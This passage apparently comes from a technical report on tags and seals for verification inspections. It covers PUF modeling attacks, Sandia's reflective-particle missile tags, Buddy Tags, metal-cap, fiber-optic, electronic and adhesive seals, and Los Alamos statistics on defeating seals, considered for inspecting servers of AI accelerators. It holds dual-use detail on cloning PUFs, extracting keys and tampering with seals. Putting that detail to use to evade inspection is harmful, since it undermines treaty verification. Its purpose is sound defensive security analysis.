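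Becker considered a simpler rule in which the tag and the verifier choose each challenge together, so that neither can repeat one. But then the verifier cannot prepare a list of responses in advance and needs a software model of the PUF to check the answers. Anyone who obtains that model can imitate the chip, so it must be kept secret, like a key. The commercial tags already relied on such a model. Each tag carried an encrypted copy of its own model weights, and every reader that checked tags offline held the key to decrypt them. A thief who extracted that key from a reader could have cloned tags without any machine learning.

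Hiding the responses has a similar drawback. Gassend and colleagues suggested that the chip hash its responses before releasing them. This stops an attacker outside the chip from modeling the PUF, but one wrong bit changes the whole hash, so the chip must correct errors first. That requires helper data, and Becker warns that attackers can use it to work out which responses are unstable. An attacker who can read signals inside the chip can also record the responses before the chip hashes them, which Rührmair and colleagues consider easier than measuring the delays.

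Designers can hide part of the challenge instead, as in the interpose PUF. *Systematically Evaluation of Challenge Obfuscated APUFs* (2022) covers several designs of this type and notes that a neural network with three hidden layers had modeled small interpose PUFs before the splitting attack. The hidden bits can also leak through the chip's power consumption. *Making Obfuscated PUFs Secure Against Power Side-Channel Based Modeling Attacks* demonstrates such an attack on one design and proposes two countermeasures that withstood it.

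Rührmair and colleagues describe a different defence against compact models, PUFs that hold so much random information that every response is independent of the others. An attacker therefore can't use recorded responses to predict new ones. Such PUFs are large and slow to read. The slowness is part of the protection, because an attacker with enough time can still record all the responses, and a holder has enough time between annual inspections.

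### No proof to fall back on

Gassend and colleagues wrote in 2002 that it would be "very satisfying" to base a silicon PUF on a known hard problem. Cryptographers do this for many schemes by proving that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. The proof covers every attack, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the problem really is hard.

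The interpose PUF's security proof covered a list of known attacks and included an argument that logistic regression could not model the design. Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues replied that this was true only when logistic regression was applied to the whole PUF at once. Their attack applied it to each half separately.

They also doubt that anyone can prove a compact PUF secure without an unproven assumption. Anyone who guesses a chip's weights can quickly check whether they reproduce the known responses. A proof that no fast method can find the weights would therefore seem to imply that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. Ordinary ciphers and hash functions have the same limitation, and people trust them because many experts have tried and failed to break them. Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues expect silicon PUFs to reach that stage after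 more rounds of attack and repair.

However, the designer of an XOR arbiter PUF has much less room for a safety margin than the user of an RSA key, a common type of signing key. Adding chains to the PUF increases the noise, while lengthening an RSA key doesn't make its signatures less reliable.

Some PUFs have a security proof based on learning parity with noise, the hard problem of finding a secret string of bits from many equations, some of which are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues exclude these PUFs from the search for a practical design because they need too much circuitry. An AI accelerator has far more room than a radio tag and could probably fit one. But it also has room for ordinary digital signatures, so a strong PUF would be worth adding only if it offered something that a well-protected key does not.

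If the inspector's eight accelerators answered challenges with arbiter-type PUFs, the design would have to resist today's attacks and any that appear before the final inspection. A holder with free access to the PUFs could collect hundreds of millions of responses in an afternoon, store them, and wait for someone to publish a better attack.

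## Reflective-particle tags for counting weapons

In the 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, developed a tag to let inspectors recognize individual Soviet missiles. The tag is a patch of clear plastic full of tiny reflective crystals, so an attacker has no circuit to model or key to extract.

### Finding one missile too many

The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned a whole class of medium-range missiles, so a single sighting would prove a violation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they were also negotiating, would only limit the number of long-range missiles, so an inspector who saw one could not tell whether it exceeded the limit. Satellites could count missile silos, but some newer missiles moved on trucks and trains.

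If every permitted missile carries a tag, any missile without one is illegal. Fetter and Garwin give an example of how well this could work. Suppose the holder has put 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each missile in the part they search. After four inspections a year for two years, the chance that they have found at least one is:

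1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

The exponent is 100 illegal missiles times eight inspections. The formula doesn't include the number of missiles the treaty allows, so inspectors never have to count the legal ones. But with ten illegal missiles instead of 100, the chance of finding one falls to about 15%.

Fetter and Garwin accepted that tags cannot reveal a secret stockpile of illegal missiles that the holder keeps where inspectors never look. But if inspectors checked tags at every known factory, test site and repair depot, the holder would need secret facilities to maintain and test the extra missiles.

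The same rule could apply to other weapons. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, considered it for a treaty that might limit more than 140,000 tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons in 21 countries. A year later, a study for the Pentagon concluded that tagging a large share of the weapons in active military units would be impractical and that the parties would probably never agree to it.

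### How the tag works

Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, describes the tag that Sandia developed for missiles. The crystals are hematite, an iron ore that breaks into irregular flakes with shiny, flat faces. Most are between a tenth and a quarter of a millimeter across. An inspection system based on the tag works like this:

1. Someone mixes the crystals into a clear liquid resin, daubs the mixture onto the item and hardens it with an ultraviolet lamp.
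2. The inspector lines up a reader, which contains a camera and several lights, with marks on the tag.
3. The reader turns on one light at a time and stores a picture for each. The START reader had 20 lights, while a later version has four.
4. At the next visit, the inspector repeats the reading, and software compares each new picture with the stored one taken under the same light.

Each crystal face acts as a small mirror. It appears as a bright spot only if it is tilted to reflect the light into the camera, so most crystals stay dark in any one picture. Tolk compares the result to a starry sky. When a different light comes on, different crystals shine.

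The START software kept only the brightest 1% of the pixels in each picture. It shifted and rotated the new picture until it fitted the stored one as well as possible, then calculated a score:

score = 100 × Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two pictures. Identical pictures score 100, and pictures with no bright pixels in common score 0. Brightening one whole picture doesn't change the score. The 20 lights gave 20 scores, and the software used their median to decide whether the tag was the right one.

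### Why a flat copy fails

Don Bauder, who started this work at Sandia, believed that a counterfeiter can copy any designed pattern, any surface feature and any flat picture, however complicated. Tolk's example of a designed pattern is the hologram on credit cards, which counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently copied. Bauder thought a random pattern in more than two dimensions was the hardest to copy.

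A photograph of the tag would show the same pattern of bright spots under every light, but the real tag's pattern changes with the light. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues found, in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, that two pictures of one tag under different lights differ as much as pictures of two different tags. A counterfeiter therefore has to put thousands of crystals in the right places and give each one the right tilt. The four-light reader can measure a crystal's tilt to within about 1.7 degrees.

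A genuine tag is no use if the holder can peel it off and stick it on another missile. The resin therefore has to stick to the surface more strongly than it holds together, so that the tag breaks up when someone lifts it. The resin also holds the crystals in place, so breaking it destroys their pattern.

Pull tests suggest that this works on most surfaces. During the START program, tags tended to break apart well before they came off. Merkle, Horak and colleagues, in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, tested a possible new epoxy resin on several materials, and the samples typically broke inside the resin. On painted steel at −50 °C, however, the paint failed first, so a tag on a painted surface may be only as hard to remove as the paint.

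### Testing the tag for START

The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency hired the contractor BDM in 1989 to help turn laboratory tags into equipment that inspectors could use. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994) describes the results.

In a field test in November 1990, ordinary operators made tags on samples of missile materials and read them at a workbench, then read tags on mock-ups of weapons in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and cold. The team predicted that the system would mistake one tag for another only about twice in 100 million comparisons. But it rejected too many genuine tags, especially in extreme cold, which also drained the portable power supplies before the reader was warm enough to work. Bright sunlight degraded the pictures, and match scores were generally lower when a different reader had taken the stored pictures.

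BDM and Sandia modified two of the ten readers, and BDM used new readings to choose a threshold for the median score. The requirement was at most one false acceptance and one false rejection in a million. The team calculated the consequences of two possible thresholds:

| Lowest median score that passes | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 in 1 million | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 41.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

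The team chose a threshold of 20.6. The figures in the last column, like the error rate for blank paper, come from extending fitted curves far beyond the data, and they apply only to a different tag made at random. If all the bright spots are about equally bright, and a copy has as many as the original, the score is roughly the percentage of spots in the right place. A copy would therefore pass if about 21% of its spots were in the right place in just over half of the 20 pictures.

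That is still difficult to make, and besides the software, the inspector had a video microscope for examining the crystals and looking for signs of tampering. Raising the threshold to 41.2 would require a counterfeiter to get about twice as many spots right, but would cause one false alarm in every 1,000 readings.

The program also tested ways to identify a missile without attaching anything to it. One used ultrasound to record the random structure of the fiberglass or graphite composite in a missile's casing. It rarely confused two samples, but it rejected genuine ones too often because the scanner had to return to almost exactly the same position. Another tag contained a network of diodes whose response to a radio signal changed too much with temperature.

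START used none of the tags developed for it. The Pentagon ordered BDM to stop work on the reflective-particle system in April 1991, and the two countries signed the treaty that July. Fuller (2006), in *US START TID Development Program*, writes that the treaty instead used unique identifiers that the host country supplied and applied itself. Fuller, who managed the Department of Energy's part of the work, puts the cost of the whole effort at about $30 million over six years. He suggests that one or both governments may have found the tags too complicated or intrusive, or that political expediency may have decided the matter.

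### Later tests

Sandia returned to the tag with better cameras and software. In 2009, Gonzales and colleagues tested a new comparison method on 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, taken under four lights. The software finds small distinctive areas in each picture and looks for a single combination of shift, rotation and scaling that lines up the areas in two pictures. The score is the share of areas in the new picture that fit.

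The team chose one picture of each tag and compared it with the whole collection:

| Pictures compared | Comparisons | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tag, same light | 1,005 | 45.5% | 3.28% | 55.4% |
| Different tag or different light | 1,192,297 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

Any threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% would have sorted every pair correctly. The gap is narrower than the averages suggest because some pictures were out of focus. The team then added a second check, which rejects a match if the software had to move, turn or resize the picture more than slightly. This check also sorted every pair correctly.

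Zero errors in 1,005 genuine pairs means the false rejection rate is probably below about 0.3%, if the pairs were independent. That would still allow up to 30 false alarms at a site with 10,000 tagged items. A more serious limitation, which Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged, was that the software could tell whether two pictures showed the same tag but not whether someone had altered a small part of it.

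A year later, Merkle and colleagues tested a portable prototype with two lights. Operators read three tags a total of 1,543 times, removing and repositioning the reader each time. The system worked in 86% of the trials and recognized the tag in all of those. The other 14% failed because of software problems, mostly in reading the printed label that identifies which stored pictures the computer should use. At that rate, an inspector who read eight tags per visit would have at least one failure on about 70% of visits, though trying again might solve it. These trials show that an operator can line up the reader reliably, but three tags are too few to say much about the tags themselves.

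Both systems needed precise alignment, which later readers achieved by docking onto a frame around the tag. But some hosts do not want inspectors' equipment to touch a weapon, and a flat frame does not fit a curved surface. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, built a reader that works from about 10 cm away. Its screen shows the operator how to position it, and its camera takes a burst of about 100 pictures once the alignment is good enough.

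The team tested a handheld reader on two tags, with three lights and four pictures for each. All 24 comparisons of a tag with itself scored between 7.9% and 35.6%, above the team's arbitrary 5% threshold. Five comparisons between the two tags scored almost zero. The test shows that a handheld reader can work, but the sample is far too small to give an error rate.

The handheld reader has to tolerate some tilt, so it is worse at detecting a crystal at the wrong angle. Its tolerance is about 6 degrees, compared with 1.7 for the docking reader. But its sharper camera records the crystals' shapes and positions more precisely. Smartt and colleagues estimated that, overall, the handheld reader's pictures were about three times as distinctive. They called this estimate very rough, and it measures how unusual a picture is, not how hard a tag is to copy.

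### Known weaknesses

Even a tag that nobody can peel off can be moved along with the part it is attached to, like the tag on the tank's fender. For START, the developers planned to tag the first-stage rocket motor, and according to Fuller, a tag was acceptable only if removing it would damage the weapon.

Weather can make a genuine tag fail. In the START program's tests, tags on composite materials survived without significant problems, but on aluminum and steel, rust and corrosion around the tags lowered the scores by more than 15 points in the salt fog and fungus tests. Inspectors also have to decide whether scratches and dents are accidental. Merkle and colleagues were still working on software to distinguish a scratched tag from one with a piece cut out.

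Poor alignment can also cause false alarms. Tolk says the reader generally has to return to within about a millimeter of its earlier position, or the pattern of reflections changes significantly.

As with paper fingerprints, the comparison is worthless if a cheat controls the reader or the stored pictures. The START developers assumed that inspectors could protect their own equipment, but that is not always possible. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, mention inspections in which the host applies the tag and reads it while the inspector watches.

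Finally, a tag has to resist counterfeiting with future manufacturing tools as well as current ones. Smartt and colleagues warn that a single technical advance by an adversary could make inspection equipment obsolete. Tolk thought that for some systems a cheat might spend several million dollars on each counterfeit.

### What is public about attacks on the tag

Fuller reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, defeated the first version of the tag in 1988 or 1989 for the military's Joint Staff, but does not say how or how long it took. Sandia then improved the tag, Livermore attacked the new version, and in 1991 or 1992 a government working group accepted it.

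The government classified much of this work, especially the methods and successes of the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Livermore copied the first tag, moved it to another object or tricked the device that reads it. They also cannot judge how hard Livermore tried to defeat the second tag.

Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a "properly designed" tag of this kind. Both this and Fuller's account could be true, since Livermore may have defeated the first version without copying it, or Tolk may not have considered that version properly designed. Sandia's later papers also say the tag has proved resistant to counterfeiting, but they give no details of the attacks it resisted.

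The published performance tests do not show whether a tag can be counterfeited, because they compared genuine tags with one another. To see how their reader would respond to a counterfeit, Smartt and colleagues showed it a different genuine tag. The result of the classified tests may not apply to newer versions. Merkle and colleagues say that replacing the original resin with epoxy would require a new study of the tag's security.

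The public evidence shows only that random tags can be told apart very reliably and that government experts who had seen the attacks accepted the improved design. How much a copy would cost today is unknown.

### A tag that stays beside the weapon

Nuclear warheads are harder to tag than missiles. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) explains that a host may refuse to have anything attached to a warhead because the attachment could affect safety or performance. Reading the tag would also bring inspectors close to a secret object, and tracking individual warheads could reveal how the host moves them.

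Sandia proposed the Buddy Tag in the early 1990s as a way around these objections. The tag is a device that stays near a weapon instead of on it. The inspecting country gives the host one tag for each declared weapon, and any tag can stand for any weapon. When a weapon moves to another site, a tag has to go with it.

An inspection begins with a surprise announcement, after which no weapons or tags may enter or leave the chosen site. The inspectors check that each Buddy Tag is genuine and that nobody has moved it since the announcement. Then they count the weapons from a distance. If there are more weapons than tags, the host has broken the limit.

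Glaser and colleagues use the example of a host that declares 50 warheads but keeps 60, split between two sites. The host has only 50 tags, so if each site holds 30 warheads, it could tag all of them at one site but would be ten tags short at the other. Inspectors who picked a site at random would have a 50% chance of catching the host, and after four such inspections the chance would be about 94%.

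This depends on the tag showing whether someone has moved it. Otherwise the host could bring in the missing ten tags after learning which site the inspectors had chosen.

### The Sandia and Princeton prototype

Researchers at Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea of the Buddy Tag and presented a prototype design in 2016. The design includes a small Raspberry Pi computer, batteries that last just over 24 hours and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. A green light means that the Buddy Tag has stayed in place for the required time, and a red light means that it has moved. The outer case needs seals, and the team planned to add a reflective-particle tag to identify the Buddy Tag rather than the warhead.

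The team required the device to report any move of more than 1 meter and to ignore moves of less than 0.75 meters. They described these distances as somewhat arbitrary. The main concern is that someone may have brought the tag from another site, which could be many kilometers away.

Even so, detecting the movement is difficult. The sensor measures acceleration, and the computer has to add up the readings once to get the speed and again to get the distance. A small constant error a therefore grows with the square of the time t:

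false distance = ½ × a × t²

The prototype's sensor cost $8,600 and can register changes of about 2 millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. A constant error of that size would look like a move of 1 meter after about five minutes, and 73 km after a day. The 2016 design therefore assumes the tag is still unless the acceleration exceeds a threshold. A passing truck can cause false alarms if the threshold is too low, but a threshold that is too high could miss a slow, careful move.

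One reviewer suggested using a satellite positioning receiver, which costs less than $20. It is accurate only to about 2.5 meters, but that would be enough to show that a tag had come from another site. However, the host might be able to block or imitate the satellite signals, and a warhead store may be underground. Another reviewer suggested that the host switch the tags on only after the announcement, so that they record nothing between inspections. The treaty would then need a deadline short enough that the host could not bring in more tags first.

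After the announcement, the host could also try to remove the surplus warheads instead of bringing in more tags, so someone has to watch the site until the inspectors arrive. Warheads are much smaller than missiles and easier to smuggle out, and the project did not address how to stop this.

The most common criticism is that the host could display mock-ups, because a Buddy Tag shows only that there is one tag for each item, not which item it is or whether it is real. DeLand and colleagues reply that the host would then have to guard and maintain the real warheads in secret. They also suggest sealing the containers or measuring a random sample to confirm that they hold real warheads. Either step would bring back some of the intrusion that the Buddy Tag was meant to avoid.

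## How fiber-optic and adhesive seals show that something was opened

A tag can show an inspector that a server is the same one as last year, but the tag would look the same if someone had since lifted the lid and replaced the accelerators. The inspector needs a seal to detect that the server was opened.

### What a seal claims

A seal is designed so that opening the container changes how the seal looks. Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, adds that this evidence of entry should be unambiguous and impossible to erase. A seal does not need to keep anyone out. Most come off with a pair of pliers, and according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the seals that nuclear inspectors use provide no physical protection.

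"Tamper-evident" is a more accurate term for packaging than "tamper-proof", because no foil lid or shrink-wrap can keep people out, but it describes an aim and not always a result. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) report that they opened and reclosed a dozen common kinds of tamper-evident packaging without leaving obvious traces. They count a seal as defeated only if the attacker puts it back, or replaces it with a copy, and the inspector doesn't notice. Tearing a seal off doesn't defeat it, because the inspector will see that it is missing.

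A sealing system consists of the container, the wire or cable that holds it shut, and the seal itself, and an inspector has to examine all three. Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) showed why in *TID Environmental Performance Testing*, which tested seals for Mayak, a Russian store for material from nuclear weapons. They built a full-scale model of the cover that closes each storage tube. A metal seal fitted into the cover, but someone could quite possibly have lifted the cover and put it back without disturbing the seal. Two extra holes and a small welded box would have solved the problem, but the team understood that changing the design would cost too much and delay construction. They concluded that no internationally accepted seal would work adequately on that cover.

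A cheat can also bypass the seal by going through the container wall. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) describes this as a complex problem that still gets too little attention, partly because the container usually belongs to the facility, not the inspectors. One solution is a laser scanner that maps the cracks, pits and dents in the container's surface, so inspectors can tell whether someone has cut it open and welded it shut. A server is harder to seal than a steel cask because it has openings for air and cables, and technicians have to replace some of its parts.

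### The life of a metal cap seal

The IAEA has used the same basic seal since the 1960s, with a wire and a coin-sized cap made of copper and brass. Much of its security comes from how people handle it before and after attaching it to a container.

A new type of seal must pass a vulnerability assessment by an independent organization before the IAEA deploys it, according to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010).

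Each metal cap then needs its own identity. Tanner and colleagues, who followed the IAEA's procedure, heated the bottom half of each cap on a hotplate, melted dots of solder onto the inside, scratched a random design into them and photographed the result. This photograph is the seal's enrollment. The inspectorate must keep it secret as well as unaltered, because anyone who saw it in advance could start making a copy. Each seal also has a number. *Choosing Seals* (2011) recommends marking it on every separate part, deep enough that nobody can easily buff it off, because otherwise a cheat could combine parts from two seals.

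Blank seals have to be kept locked up and counted until an inspector needs them. A stolen blank has the wrong scratches, but it gives a counterfeiter genuine metal to work with.

To apply the seal, the inspector passes the wire through the container's fastening and threads both ends through holes in one half of the cap. The inspector crimps the ends together in a metal sleeve, then snaps the two halves of the cap shut over it. The inspector records the seal's number, the date and what the seal closes.

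Poor workmanship at this stage can cause a false alarm later. Tanner and colleagues hung a cord from each of about 70 seals and let a 5-pound weight fall 30 cm on the end of it. The sleeve gave way in nine seals, all of which had a type of sleeve that was harder to crimp.

While the seal is in place, an inspector can read the number, look along the wire and pull on it. The scratches that identify the seal are inside, so confirming its identity requires cutting the wire and taking the seal to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The seal must stay in the inspector's custody on the way, because someone who swapped it would also be replacing the evidence.

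At headquarters, technicians compare the solder and scratches with the original photograph. To do this, Tanner and colleagues cut around the edge of each cap without disturbing the base. The cut seal cannot be reused, but a counterfeiter could still learn from the pieces what a genuine seal looks like inside, so the pieces should not leave the building intact.

The evidence is reliable only if nobody can reopen the cap, splice the wire or reproduce the marks without leaving a trace the technicians can see. Because the marks don't show anything about the wire, the IAEA planned to test it with an eddy-current probe, which uses a changing magnetic field to find places where someone has cut and rejoined metal.

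### A passive seal that inspectors can check on site

Around 2011 the IAEA was checking about 20,000 metal caps a year, work it described as very labor-intensive. A replacement had to be better without being much more expensive or awkward to use, and *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes developing one as balancing cost, security and usability.

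The result is the field-verifiable passive seal, called passive because it uses no power while attached. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, the seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and an inspector can attach it without tools. A dedicated reader with its own lens and light takes three reference photographs of the new seal and sends them to headquarters. When an inspector returns, the reader takes new photographs to compare with the originals, and the inspector learns immediately whether someone has tampered with the seal. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, and where and when they did so. Inspectors used to write these details down by hand.

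The main change is therefore that an inspector can find a problem with the new seal while still at the container, rather than after returning to Vienna, as with a metal cap. But the new check relies more on the reader and the reference photographs, whereas technicians in Vienna could cut a metal cap apart and examine the inside.

It also relies on the patterns etched into the seal being too difficult to copy. Bauder warned that a counterfeiter can copy any designed pattern. This warning applies if the etching follows a design file, but applies less if it contains random detail that the reader can measure.

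The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it was still gradually replacing the metal cap.

### A fingerprint made by closing the seal

A passive fiber-optic seal uses a cable that carries light instead of a metal wire, because a wire has no easily readable identity. The best-known example, the Cobra seal, has a cable of 64 plastic fibers in a black jacket and a body made from a single piece of clear polycarbonate.

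The inspector cuts a length of cable, passes it through the container's fastening and pushes both ends into the seal body. A tool then drives in pins that clamp the cable and a blade that cuts some of its fibers, and nobody controls which ones. Harvey, in *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards*, described the same principle for an earlier design with a hinged body and a serrated blade.

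To read the seal, the inspector attaches a camera that shines light into the ends of the loop. Intact fibers look bright, and damaged ones look dim or dark. If each of the 64 fibers were equally likely to survive or be damaged, independently of the others, all 2⁶⁴ patterns would be equally likely. The real variety is probably much smaller, because a blade tends to cut neighboring fibers together. However, the picture also shows how the fibers happen to lie in the cable, which adds some variety.

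Someone who cuts the loop to open the container can fit a new cable, but closing the seal on it produces a new random pattern. Or they can rejoin the old cable, fiber by fiber. If they join an intact fiber to one that the blade severed, a bright spot goes dark, and even a correct joint usually loses some light.

The pattern doesn't exist until the seal closes, so a thief who steals blank seals or bribes the manufacturer cannot learn it in advance. The metal cap lacks this advantage because someone has to make, photograph and protect its marks beforehand. With the fiber-optic seal, the inspector still has to take the reference picture immediately after closing the seal and keep that picture safe.

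Tanner and colleagues found that the pictures can reveal changes too small to see by eye. They hung a 50-pound weight from each Cobra seal for a minute and at first thought that all of them had passed. When they compared the pictures, three were blurred because the cable had slipped slightly inside the body. All three came from the seals that workers had closed by hammering the blade down with a screwdriver after the closing tool broke. An inspector who found a blurred picture in the field would have to decide whether an attack or a bad tool had caused it.

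The team tested 70 seals of each main type. Even if all 70 had passed, the team could have concluded with 90% confidence only that fewer than 3.2% of such seals would fail. At eight per server, 10,000 accelerators need 1,250 servers. With one seal on each server, a 3.2% failure rate would mean 40 accidental failures to investigate. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would have had to test 230 seals with no failures.

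The fiber pattern identifies the loop, but a cheat might also open or replace the body. The COBRA V version has reflective particles molded into the plastic, which work like the missile tags, and the same picture records both patterns. Ystesund's *Python fiber optic seal* describes a Sandia seal with a separate fingerprint for the seal itself and a cable designed to be harder to attack. Every seal of this kind assumes that nobody can open and restore the loop or the body without changing what the camera sees, and both features strengthen that assumption.

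Tanner and colleagues paid $32 for a Cobra seal and $1 for a metal cap, plus about $10,000 for the camera system. These prices help explain why, around 2013, the IAEA used about 1,200 Cobra seals and 18,000 metal caps a year.

### Loops that keep watch

A passive seal can show that someone opened a container, but not when. An active seal checks its loop continuously and keeps a log.

The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light around a loop of glass fiber about every 125 milliseconds. If a pulse doesn't arrive, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. To cut the fiber without creating a log entry, an attacker would have to rejoin it between two pulses. The part that carries the light is 9 micrometers across, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it in that time.

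The log makes the seal useful for containers that people have to open regularly. The operator can open one for maintenance, close it and declare the time, and an inspector can later compare the declaration with the log. The loop can be more than 1,000 meters long, and inspectors can read the seal remotely.

These seals also let the inspectorate delegate some of the work. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* allows the operator to attach an EOSS if an inspector checks it before anyone removes it. The need to delegate will grow at sites such as Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) expects people to seal and unseal casks about once a day for several decades. But if the operator attaches the seal, the inspector needs another way to find out what was in the container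 when it was sealed.

These components make the seal a small computer and give an attacker more targets. An attacker could try to drain the battery, reset the clock, edit the log or steal the key, none of which a passive seal has. An inspector who reads an EOSS sees a message about the loop's history that the seal has authenticated with a secret key, not the history itself. Someone who copied the key could build a substitute that always reports a closed loop, just as a laptop with copied keys could respond in place of the eight accelerators.

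The EOSS protects its keys by erasing them if anyone opens its housing. Small switches detect the opening, and a foil with fine wires detects drilling. Erasing takes power, so the seal has an emergency battery that lasts about ten years. Its two main batteries last about two years.

Relying on a battery also makes tampering harder to recognize. Johnston and colleagues note that some attacks involve removing the battery or slowly lowering its voltage, and that nobody can reliably tell a battery failure from tampering in any electronic seal. An inspector who finds a dead seal must therefore either ignore a possible intrusion or risk accusing someone over a flat battery. Good maintenance makes this choice rare. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, its cameras, detectors and electronic seals are more than 99.9% reliable.

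Adding electronics doesn't necessarily improve a seal. Tanner and colleagues tested a metal cap with a memory chip that holds a serial number. It cost $10 instead of $1 and was quicker to read, but static electricity easily damaged the chip. The cap and wire were unchanged, so the chip helped the inspector identify the seal without making it harder to open and close.

The IAEA has started to replace the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four countries by August 2025. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key signatures. The EOSS uses shared secret keys, so anyone who can check its messages can also forge them. With signatures, the IAEA could let a host country check the seal's messages without being able to forge them.

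### Erasing the proof that nobody came in

Johnston and colleagues think a basic flaw of ordinary seals is that they must preserve evidence of an opening until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. They propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret showing that nobody has opened the container and erases that secret at the first sign of entry.

Their prototype, the Time Trap, has a light sensor and sits inside the container. Its parts cost $8. Every minute it calculates a new two-letter code from the time and a secret key. When the sensor detects light, the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and that minute's code. An inspector who opens the container checks that the display shows the current time and the right code. Because the key is erased at the first opening, an intruder who opened the container last month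 can't work out today's code.

Each letter is one of 13, so an intruder who builds a substitute has a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the code correctly, which is good protection for one box. A holder who opened all 1,250 servers and guessed each time would expect to get about seven right and more than 1,200 wrong. The seal still depends on its electronics, because an intruder can defeat it by reading the key before the sensor reacts or by opening the container without triggering the sensor.

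### Labels that break when someone peels them

An adhesive seal is a label stuck across the joint between a lid and its container. Like the resin of a reflective-particle tag, it has to stick to the surface more strongly than it holds together.

Manufacturers have several ways of making the damage visible. Tanner and colleagues describe these examples:

- **3M Confirm** has a logo formed by tiny glass beads in a brittle layer, which breaks up when someone disturbs the label.
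- **3M TED** has colored markings on facing layers. Peeling hides one set and exposes another.
- **MIKOH SubScribe** splits between its layers and reveals a honeycomb pattern. This is a type of void pattern, in which some areas separate and others don't.
- **Alcan/OTF** has a hidden image that appears through a change of color when someone peels, punctures or slits the label.

An adhesive seal does not work if the label can be removed whole. On an oily or dusty surface, the bond to the container may be weaker than the layers inside the label, so an intruder could lift the label and press it back down. Tanner and colleagues cleaned their steel test plates with glass cleaner and washed them several times with ethanol to remove machine oil. For a test on a steel drum, they sanded off rust and then let the adhesive cure for at least 72 hours, because the bond is not at full strength on the day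 the label is applied. They found that the hardest job was completely removing old labels to make room for new ones.

Cold can make an adhesive brittle and heat can soften it, and temperature changes make metal and plastic expand or contract by different amounts. *Choosing Seals* advises users of brittle labels to consider thermal effects. In Tanner and colleagues' tests, the labels spent four days at −20 °C, four days at 50 °C and ten days in changing heat and humidity. A few developed small bubbles, which later disappeared, and none failed. When the team shook the drum, however, two of six etched aluminum labels came loose where the locking ring met the drum.

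These conditions are probably at least as harsh as those on the outside of a server in a cooled building, so a good label should survive there. But the tests measured only wear, and nobody tried to remove the labels. The IAEA uses adhesive seals only for jobs of 24 hours or less, and Tanner and colleagues suggest them for securing equipment during a lunch break. Sandia mentions research into inks that permanently change color when exposed to extreme temperatures or solvents, both of which can loosen an adhesive.

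A label is therefore reliable evidence only if its bond to that particular surface stays stronger than its inner layers, even when someone heats, cools or wets it, and if nobody can get a second label with the same number. Labels cost 5 cents to $1 each, so a holder can buy plenty for practice.

### Glitter and lacquer

Some laptop owners make their own seals by painting glitter nail polish over the case screws. The flakes settle at random, and the owner photographs them. Turning a screw cracks the polish. To check the laptop later, the owner takes another photograph from the same position and switches between the two on a screen, so that any flake that has moved appears to jump.

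This is close to Fetter and Garwin's idea of glitter in epoxy, except that the owner is the verifier and the suspect is a hotel employee or customs officer who has the laptop for an hour, far less time than a holder who keeps a server for a year. Plain lacquer also works, but the owner can compare only its edges, bubbles and brush marks.

The owner must keep the photograph somewhere an intruder cannot reach, not on the laptop itself. As with the missile tags, the owner should photograph the seal with the light in several positions, to guard against a flat printed copy. The lacquer must stick to both the screw and the case. On smooth plastic, an intruder may be able to lift the whole film in one piece and put it back. An inspector could seal a server's screws this way for almost nothing, but would also have to check that the lid cannot come off with the screws still in place.

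## How seals and labels are defeated

In the early 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory began trying to open seals and close them again without an inspector noticing. Its members eventually included physicists, mechanical technicians, an artist and a former car body repairman. By 2006 the team, led by Roger Johnston, had studied 244 seal designs in detail and found at least one way to defeat each. Johnston later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory.

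### What the Los Alamos team found

Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports 393 successful attacks on the 244 designs. The table covers only the fastest attack on each design:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
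| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

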